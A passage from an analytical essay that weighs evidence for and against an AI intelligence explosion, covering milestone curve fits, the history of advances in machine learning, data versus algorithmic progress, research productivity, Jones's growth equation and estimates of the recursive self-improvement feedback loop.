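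Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, tried to remove the arbitrary starting point by looking for the end date that best fitted a list of milestones, rather than counting back from the present. Kurzweil had taken the list from the physicist Theodore Modis. The best date was 2029, and each interval between milestones is close to half the time remaining until then. The fitted equation has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean that it accounts for all the variation. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027.

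Even a fit this good is weak evidence for the 2029 date. Moving the date to 2229 would lengthen the expected interval after an event 10,000 years ago by only 2 percent, but the interval after an event in 1950 would grow from 38 years to 136. The date therefore depends on a handful of modern milestones, and the billions of years before them on the chart have almost no influence. Korotayev thinks 2029 more likely marks the point at which a long acceleration turns into a long slowdown, and he does not expect an explosion then.

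### Modis's missing milestones

Modis's list led him to a very different conclusion from Kurzweil's. For a 2002 article, he assembled 28 milestones from thirteen sources and assumed that all were equally important (Modis, 2024, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*). He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one, so a milestone with a quick successor must have added more complexity. The last milestone had no successor yet, which left 27 values. He fitted both an exponential curve, which keeps rising, and a logistic curve, or S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

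An exponential and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until the S-curve begins to bend, but they predict different dates for later milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, written twenty years after the original article, Modis compared the predictions with events. The exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he had seen none of them. The S-curve predicted the next one in about 2033. He thought it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

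This is a better test than most in the debate, because the trend came before the events. Its weakness is that Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and he soon changed the count. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone that has already arrived, about as important as the internet, and expects the next of that size around 2050 to 2052. An AI milestone by 2025 fits neither of his curves, since it is earlier than the S-curve predicts and later than the exponential does.

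The same test applies to Korotayev's equation. Starting from a milestone in 1995, about when the internet reached the public, the equation puts the next three at roughly 2012, 2020 and 2024. An enthusiast could match those dates to the image-recognition network AlexNet, the language model GPT-3 and the first reasoning models. A sceptic could reply that none of these compares with the Industrial Revolution, a typical entry on such lists, and count no milestones at those dates. Neither can be shown to be wrong without a rule for what counts as a milestone.

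In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis also argues more generally that every natural process that grows exponentially eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. That may well be true, but the level at which growth stops matters more than whether it stops. He estimates that the growth still to come is about ten times the growth so far, which leaves room for many more advances.

### Selection and recency

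Lists like these can show acceleration where there is none. Suppose major advances had always occurred at a steady rate, and the chance of an advance being listed was inversely proportional to its age. The gaps between listed events would then grow in proportion to age, producing Kurzweil's straight line. A compiler who picks two or three events for each power of ten in age, just to cover every era, will produce the same line.

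Kurzweil tried to reduce bias by plotting fifteen separate lists together, but this doesn't help if all the compilers remember the recent past better than the distant past. Shared bias might also explain why Modis and Panov, working independently in the early 2000s, produced end dates only two years apart. Researchers could test this by fitting the same equation to lists compiled in 1900, and Kelly is right if those lists point to a singularity in the early twentieth century.

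Some of the acceleration is surely real, since nobody thinks the Stone Age produced as many inventions per century as the nineteenth century did. The bias is most serious in the last few decades, which matter most for a forecast. Recent advances can be overcounted because they are easy to remember, or undercounted because people often need years to recognise which new methods later work will depend on.

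Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) compares the changes seen in two lifetimes. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers and antibiotics before she died in the 1960s. Nordmann, a philosopher born in 1956, thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference. One reader said he agreed at first, but when he tried to write down what had changed since 1957, he ended up with a very long list that included integrated circuits, personal computers, satellite navigation and MRI scanners.

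In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner divided the number of innovations in a published history of science and technology by the world's population, and found that the rate per person had peaked in 1873. The futurist John Smart objected that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where the compilers of such histories do not notice it. Even if Huebner's count is complete, it does not show that the intervals between innovations have lengthened, because the world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005. Innovations per person could have fallen by three quarters while the number each year stayed the same.

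Productivity figures make it unnecessary to list major advances, because they weight every innovation by its effect on economic output. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that productivity in the United States rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984, but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. This slowdown is strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim that technology in general is accelerating, though it barely affects Good's version of the forecast.

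### Five advances in machine learning

The dates are firmer for machine learning, and it is easier to see what was missing at each stage. Short histories of the field usually include the perceptron (1958), backpropagation (1986), AlexNet (2012), the transformer (2017) and reasoning models (2024). The gaps between them were 28, 26, 5 and 7 years.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was a simple network of artificial neurons that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. Because it had only one adjustable layer, it could not learn some very easy distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can learn them, but researchers had no accepted way to train such networks. By 1971, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand.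 To build one medical program, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements.

Backpropagation solved the training problem. It works backward from the error in a network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed, so that a program can adjust them all. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, but Paul Werbos had already described its use for neural networks in his 1974 thesis. The idea therefore existed for the last 12 of the 28 years, but the field lacked interest, funding and computers fast enough to make it worth trying.

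The next delay was mostly due to a lack of data and computing power. In 1989, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. This type of network looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Twenty-three years later, in 2012, a convolutional network called AlexNet won an image-recognition competition. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15 percent of the images, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

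Unlike LeCun in 1989, AlexNet's creators had 1.2 million labelled photographs and a pair of graphics chips that could train the network on them in about a week. They added some useful techniques, but no new principle on the scale of backpropagation. AI researchers had not paid for the chips' development. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games.

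The transformer, by contrast, was largely a new combination of existing ideas. Earlier language systems such as the LSTM (1997) processed a text one word at a time and kept a memory of earlier words. In 2014 researchers added a mechanism called attention, which lets a system draw directly on any word in the text. The transformer keeps attention and drops the word-by-word processing, so chips can process a whole passage at once during training.

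Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports a claim by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel points out that many researchers before 2017 had identified attention as a way to train in parallel and pass information across longer texts. If Douglas is right, the wait could have been three years instead of five, and AI systems that constantly combine ideas from neighbouring fields might shorten other waits too. But Douglas has not finished the essay that sets out his argument, and his claim is easier to make in hindsight, because researchers in 2015 faced many plausible combinations and did not know which one would work.

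The transformer's value might also have been hard to see in small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that its advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the training budgets of 2017, it would have needed about 77 times as much. But even a factor of 8 is hard to overlook, so a team that had tried the design in 2015 might well have pursued it.

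Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, became possible only after language models got larger and better. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding chains that lead to correct answers. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4, released in 2023, was good enough at using such chains that the company's researchers decided to develop the ability further. In 2018, no language model was good enough for the idea to work.

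Werbos's thesis came 12 years before backpropagation caught on, and LeCun's network came 23 years before AlexNet. So for at least 35 of the 66 years from the perceptron to reasoning models, someone had already published the main method behind the next advance. This weakens premise 2 if it means that people need decades to think of each new principle. AI researchers would not necessarily have saved all 35 years, though. They might have taken up backpropagation in the 1970s, but they would still have needed the chips and the photographs.

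Much of the fall from 28 and 26 years to 5 and 7 depends on which advances one counts, so it is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it looks.

| Advances counted | Intervals in years |
|---|---|
| The five above | 28, 26, 5, 7 |
| The five, plus convolutional networks (1989) and the LSTM (1997) | 28, 3, 8, 15, 5, 7 |
| The five without reasoning models | 28, 26, 5, then at least 9 |
| Only the perceptron, backpropagation and the transformer | 28, 31, then at least 9 |

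In the longest list, the average gap between major advances since 1986 is less than eight years, with no clear trend. The shortest list omits AlexNet because it was an old method on better hardware, and reasoning models because they refined the transformer. Someone who accepts the shortest list can still argue that the next major advance is twenty years away. The record is consistent with a wide range of forecasts because it contains few intervals and people disagree about what counts as a major advance.

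### A few major advances or many small ones

If most progress comes from small improvements, AI might improve a lot without another major advance, and the gaps between past ones would matter less. Gundlach and colleagues tested that premise by trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

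The researchers first took a small modern transformer, changed its components one at a time to older versions, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, including the switch to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction at this small scale. When the researchers tested the changes together, the reduction was only 7.9-fold, because the gains overlapped.

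Next they trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and extrapolated the trends to 2023 training budgets. The total gain was about 3,360-fold. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer contributed 352-fold, and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, contributed another 3.7-fold. The other improvements together added about 2.6-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total are calculated from their logarithms. By this measure, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total, or 88 percent when combined with Chinchilla scaling.

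Gundlach and colleagues conclude that AI progress consists of long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may depend on finding new architectures. This supports premise 1, that further major advances are needed. It also shows that one advance can keep producing gains for years, because the transformer's benefit kept growing as companies spent more on computation.

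The estimated size of the effect depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the study for estimating gains at 10^23 operations from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10^17. The revised version extrapolates only to about 10^22, still far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning, and their study does not cover reasoning models or anything else after 2023.

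Their work shows that a single rate of algorithmic progress can mislead, because the rate depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers that all use the same "mixture of experts" design, efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, because the gap widens with scale. But the models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero. A smooth upward trend can therefore continue for years after researchers have stopped finding anything new.

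Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than algorithms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that newer models look more efficient largely because developers train them on better data. Qwen3, a recent model, was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while the older Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure old forum posts, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

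The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tried to separate the effects of better data and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models using different combinations of the two and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that, at the largest scale they tried, better data had reduced the computation needed 12-fold and better models had reduced it 3.7-fold.

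These figures multiply to about 44-fold, but the best model recipe and the best data together improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. Some of the gains evidently overlap, as in Gundlach's experiments. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb material of mixed quality. Many improvements to the models were meant to make very large training runs possible, and little of that benefit shows up in small experiments.

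The two studies are compatible, despite appearing to contradict each other. Patel and Han's data start in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they miss the largest jump in Gundlach's results. Most likely, there was one major advance in 2017, and companies then spent several years exploiting it with more computation and better data. Epoch AI takes both explanations seriously but doubts that either fully accounts for the numbers.

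The importance of data both weakens and supports the long-interval argument. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by trial and error, filtering the text differently, training a model and checking whether it does better. Such work could speed up greatly without a new principle. However, most of the collections in the study are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock of text.

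### Whether another major advance is needed

Many prominent researchers think the present approach will stop producing progress before AI reaches human level. Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that making language models larger would not be enough to get there. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field has now returned to research, with much bigger computers. Transformer, an AI news site, found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but noted that several sceptics had left the leading companies to build alternatives.

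Their best evidence is sample efficiency, or how much data a learner needs to become competent. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens, or pieces of words, by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, and even 10 trillion is 50,000 times the human total. The comparison is rough because it ignores everything else a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution has built into the brain, but those things would have to make up for a 50,000-fold difference.

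Patel thinks developers have narrowed this gap little, if at all, in recent years. He thinks they have mainly provided a wider and better range of examples, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill writing sample answers and marking guides. A related complaint is that today's models largely lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, as a new employee does over months on the job. This is one reason a system that can solve a famous mathematical problem cannot take over as Patel's video editor.

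The case for present methods is that they have often produced abilities that nobody planned. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki tracks how well successive models predict text they have not seen. As this measure improved, models became able to write coherent paragraphs, then to learn from a few examples in a prompt, then to hold a conversation, and recently to do serious work in mathematics and computer security. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance which ability would appear at which level. Likewise, nobody can be sure that sample efficiency or continual learning will appear at the next level.

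Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from reasoning and other training after the initial stage. This next method arrived within about two years of 2023, when a forecaster could fairly have said that initial training was yielding smaller gains. Perplexity has since begun to improve again.

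Others accept that a new method is needed but deny that finding it will take long. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from less data, but expects them soon after AI automates its own research. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which shows that such a method is possible. Davidson therefore accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 3.

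Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, expects automated researchers to be weakest at developing new paradigms, because much of what a good researcher knows exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. He thinks collecting that knowledge would take months or years, and that the first attempts would fail. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers similar obstacles, including the possible need for millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that they would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

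In June 2026 Patel emphasised how much data models need, but by November he expected superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks models have this weakness, but he now expects AI researchers to find a way around it. Cindy Wu, a critic of his November essay, objected that defining a measure a system cannot cheat is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that researchers can find many such measures, and that these would suit any learning method. For example, they could measure how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that good methods tend to spread beyond their original purpose. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for instance, but it also works for images.

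Wu is right that such measures are difficult to define, and Patel's examples also leave out the training needed before a test. A finished system is easy to test on a video game, but developers may have to train a very large system before they have anything worth testing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might do worse than others in small experiments and better than all of them at scale. The next major advance could therefore already be published, as backpropagation was in 1974, and the remaining wait could be for someone to try it with enough computing power.

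## Measurements of research effort and the growth models built on them

Any list of major advances depends on somebody's judgement of what to include. Economists avoid this problem by choosing something they can measure every year, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and asking how much research it takes to keep it growing. If each step takes more research than the last and the number of researchers stays the same, the steps come further and further apart, as Allen and Greaves expected from their complexity brake. But AI could enormously increase the number of researchers.

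### The falling productivity of research

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the percentage growth of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year, and it now takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

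Bloom and colleagues' most famous example is the computer chip, whose capacity doubled about every two years for decades. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites their finding that research productivity in the industry fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers kept up the pace only by doing about 18 times as much research. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in research productivity for crops and medicine, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years across the American economy.

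Thorstad also cites studies of drug and agricultural research. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Developed countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly, so research productivity had roughly halved. The drug figures probably exaggerate how much scarcer ideas have become, because the cost of a drug includes clinical trials, which regulators made more demanding over the same period.

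Crop yields and transistor counts mostly reflect refinements. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen looked at major discoveries instead. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own fields and choose the more important one. Physicists favoured work from the early twentieth century, and the ratings in chemistry and medicine improved only slightly over the decades, although the number of scientists and their funding grew many times over. The survey measures the importance of each prize-winning discovery, but the committees award prizes nearly every year, so it can't show whether discoveries of a given importance now come closer together or further apart.

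### Exponential effort and linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) argued that science advances at a roughly constant speed despite exponentially growing resources. He wrote that physics did not improve fifty times as much between 1940 and 1990 as in the previous fifty years, and may have improved slightly less. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, yet most of the best algorithms dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

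Chollet explained this with a simulation of 100 possible discoveries in a new field. Each had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and took the remaining discoveries that offered the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that each discovery makes the next one harder by a constant factor, so exponentially growing effort yields only linear progress.

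He applied the same reasoning to an AI that researches AI. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the last. In his equations, the value of each new discovery falls toward zero, and the total value of all discoveries approaches a fixed limit. The AI's speed also approaches a limit, so the AI stagnates.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the stock of possible discoveries is fixed and that researchers make the best ones first. Chollet knew that new paradigms add to the stock, but he assumed that paradigms also come from a finite pool and lose value in the same way. He also accepted that progress could be exponential at first if the stock of big discoveries is large enough. His model does not specify how long that early period lasts, and a singularity could happen within it. The essay appeared in August 2012, about two months before AlexNet's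 victory, and described progress in AI as slow and linear since the 1950s.

Thorstad uses the measurements more carefully. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each catch takes longer. He argues that falling research productivity is one reason to demand strong evidence for a singularity, not that it makes one impossible. The forecast requires accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude, which he considers an extraordinary claim. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, compared with less than eighteen months in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

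Thorstad is right that these growth rates need evidence. But falling research productivity is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because research productivity measures how much work each step takes, while a singularity depends on how much time it takes.

### Harder steps in less time

Suppose one major advance takes 1,000 researchers 25 years, and each advance requires twice as much work as the one before. With a constant 1,000 researchers, the next two intervals are 50 and 100 years. If the number of researchers doubles after each advance, the interval stays at 25 years. If it quadruples, the next two intervals are 12.5 and 6.25 years, which is the halving sequence from the mathematical models. In all three cases, research productivity halves with each advance.

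In *From Grind to Grasp*, the Google DeepMind researcher Peter Sunehag (2026) accepts that further improvements in AI may require more and more work, but argues that progress can still accelerate in calendar time if people and machines can do more work at once and share more of the results. His figures include 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) on the software site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Commits are a poor measure of research, but they show how quickly the amount of machine work can grow.

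Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which each system helps produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work, and this continues from one successor to the next. A company that merely runs five times as many copies of the same model would speed up research without meeting this criterion.

The supply of people has limited how fast research effort could grow. The American economy needed to double its research effort every 13 years, which it could do by training more scientists and employing a larger share of the population in research, but not indefinitely. AI systems might remove this limit, since a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly research gets harder, which economists usually describe with an equation from Charles Jones.

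### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = kRᵛA¹⁻ᵇ,

where A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computation it needs to reach a given level of performance, R is the amount of research effort and k is a constant. The exponent v is usually 1 or less. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, the percentage growth of A is proportional to 1/Aᵇ, so when b is above zero it falls as the software improves.

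For A to keep growing at the same percentage rate, Rᵛ has to rise as fast as Aᵇ. Each doubling of research effort then brings v/b doublings of A. The ratio v/b is the return to research, and it can be estimated by dividing the technology's historical growth rate by that of research effort.

The return was about 5 for chips. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. The return is much lower for the whole American economy, at about 0.4. Effort had to double every 13 years, while income per person grew about 2 percent a year and so doubled every 35 years. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of research effort produced more than ten times as many doublings of chip capacity as of income per person.

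Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A gives

dA/dt = kA¹⁺ᵛ⁻ᵇ.

This is the growth equation from the mathematical models, where the percentage growth rate rises when the exponent is above 1. Here the exponent is above 1 when v is greater than b, that is, when the return to research is above 1.

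If v = 1 and b = 0.5, the return is 2. If the first doubling of efficiency then takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third 6. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 40 months, and the equation reaches infinity a month later. Ord showed that the real process could not reach infinity if the generation time had a minimum. The first few doublings might still come almost as quickly.

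With b = 1.5 the return is two thirds. The first doubling again takes 12 months, but the second takes 17 and the third 24. Ten doublings take 75 years. AI systems do all the research in this case too, and their number grows a thousandfold over that time. Automating research completely is therefore not enough to produce an intelligence explosion, although Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

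A return below 1 still allows a large burst of progress. If automation immediately multiplied research effort by 100 in this second case, progress would start 100 times faster and then slow down. It would return to its original pace in less than two and a half years, by which time efficiency would have risen 10,000-fold. Opponents of the long-interval argument do not need the feedback to sustain itself, provided that automation adds enough researchers at the start and nothing else holds them back.

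### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to think and to run experiments, so the two activities compete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments. If a million AI researchers have to share the chips that a thousand people previously used for experiments, many may spend their time waiting.

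How much this slows research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its ratio of chips to researchers when chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are good substitutes, and if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other.

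The table shows what happens if AI labour increases 1,000-fold while computing power for experiments stays the same, assuming that labour and computing power are equally important at first.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output | Return to research needed for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | no return is high enough |
| 1 | 32-fold | above 2 |
| 2 | 266-fold | above 1 |

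If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is 0.5, research output can never more than double, however many AI researchers there are. Extra researchers soon add almost nothing, while ideas keep getting harder to find. If the elasticity is 2, the fixed supply of experiments slows research at first but does not stop it from accelerating later. People who agree about how hard ideas are to find can therefore still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

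In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all computing power equally, the two were substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which makes each realistic experiment more expensive, the two were complements, with an elasticity below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

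The disagreement between the two estimates is about whether researchers can test ideas well enough in small experiments. If they can, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. If they have to test ideas at nearly the full size of the latest models, each experiment needs more compute as the models grow. Gundlach's experiments support the second possibility for at least some major advances, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was visible in small experiments but grew with scale.

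Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. Neither method would directly test the effect of having a thousand times as many researchers, which is far outside anyone's experience.

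Experiments are one example of the bottlenecks that Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), calls weak links. The economist Luis Garicano gives another example, clinical trials, in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but they would still need years of testing in such trials. An AI that only improves AI would not have to wait for them.

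Within AI research, the weak links may be the tasks that only people can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli objects that the usual form of Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

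An explosion requires AI to become both capable of more tasks and more efficient, each fast enough, because in the long run neither improvement helps without the other. If AI can do only 90 percent of the tasks, people have to do the remaining 10 percent, and even unlimited computing power can increase research only by a limited factor. That limit is tenfold if the tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (Amdahl's law), and about 370-fold at the elasticity of substitution Tadepalli uses, 0.61. If AI becomes capable of more tasks but no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more work.

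### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop, from better software to better AI and back to better software, by multiplying three numbers:

1. The return to research.
2. The percentage by which one more point of AI capability increases research effort.
3. The number of points of capability gained from a given improvement in software.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in computing power or human labour, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

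They put the return to research at 1. They use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, and assume that research effort also triples because staff and computing power have both grown at about that rate. For the third number, they use the finding that multiplying training computation by about 2.7 raises the ECI by about 6.5 points, and assume that better software has the same effect. To reach the threshold, each extra point then has to increase research effort by about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5). One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

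The actual increase seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any uplift. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate. At that rate, the strength of the loop is about 0.56, a little over half the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required research to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

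Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he refers to the same model and claims that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

A reasonable change to one input turns Cunningham's result into Naam's. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so an engineer who works four times faster speeds it up by less than four times. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort, making it four times as productive increases the total by only about 60 percent. The loop's strength is then 0.19, so it would have to be about 5 times stronger. If the true gain in labour productivity is twofold, the loop would have to be about 11 times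 stronger.

Other changes have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year when researchers count every kind of improvement. The table shows the strength of the loop for several of these estimates and several levels of uplift, with the other inputs held fixed and all of the uplift treated as extra research effort. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4- to 2-fold.

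| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Software improves 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination exceeds 1, and it relies on the uplift that Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. But the highest value in the table is more than twenty times the lowest, even though all the inputs come from published estimates, and no company has published the figures needed to narrow that range. Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing tenfold a year and software still only triples, the return to research is about 0.5 instead of 1, which halves every value in the middle column.

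The feedback loop may also be getting stronger. The 9 percent figure is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think that the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. A system that almost completes a research task may add little, but a slight improvement that lets it finish the task saves days of work. Their estimate is therefore evidence that the feedback was not self-sustaining over this period, but it is weak evidence about the next few years.

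Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), largely because they assume that AI has already automated all AI research. They argue that the feedback could then be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. With full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, so the only requirement is a return to research above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at exactly 1, so the two studies are much closer than their conclusions suggest. Cunningham's feedback loop is below the threshold mainly because today's AI systems do only part of the research.

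Tadepalli's estimates also put the return close to the threshold. He measures efficiency from published rates of software progress, and capability from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. An explosion requires a return above 1 for both. His best estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations.

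The 49 percent figure is not quite the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, either of which could be a bottleneck. It also assumes that capability keeps improving in the same way until people do almost none of the work. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

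Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Garicano and fellow economist Alex Imas have also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, since each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. That makes an explosion less likely, but it only means that b is above zero. An explosion is impossible in the basic model only if b is at least v.

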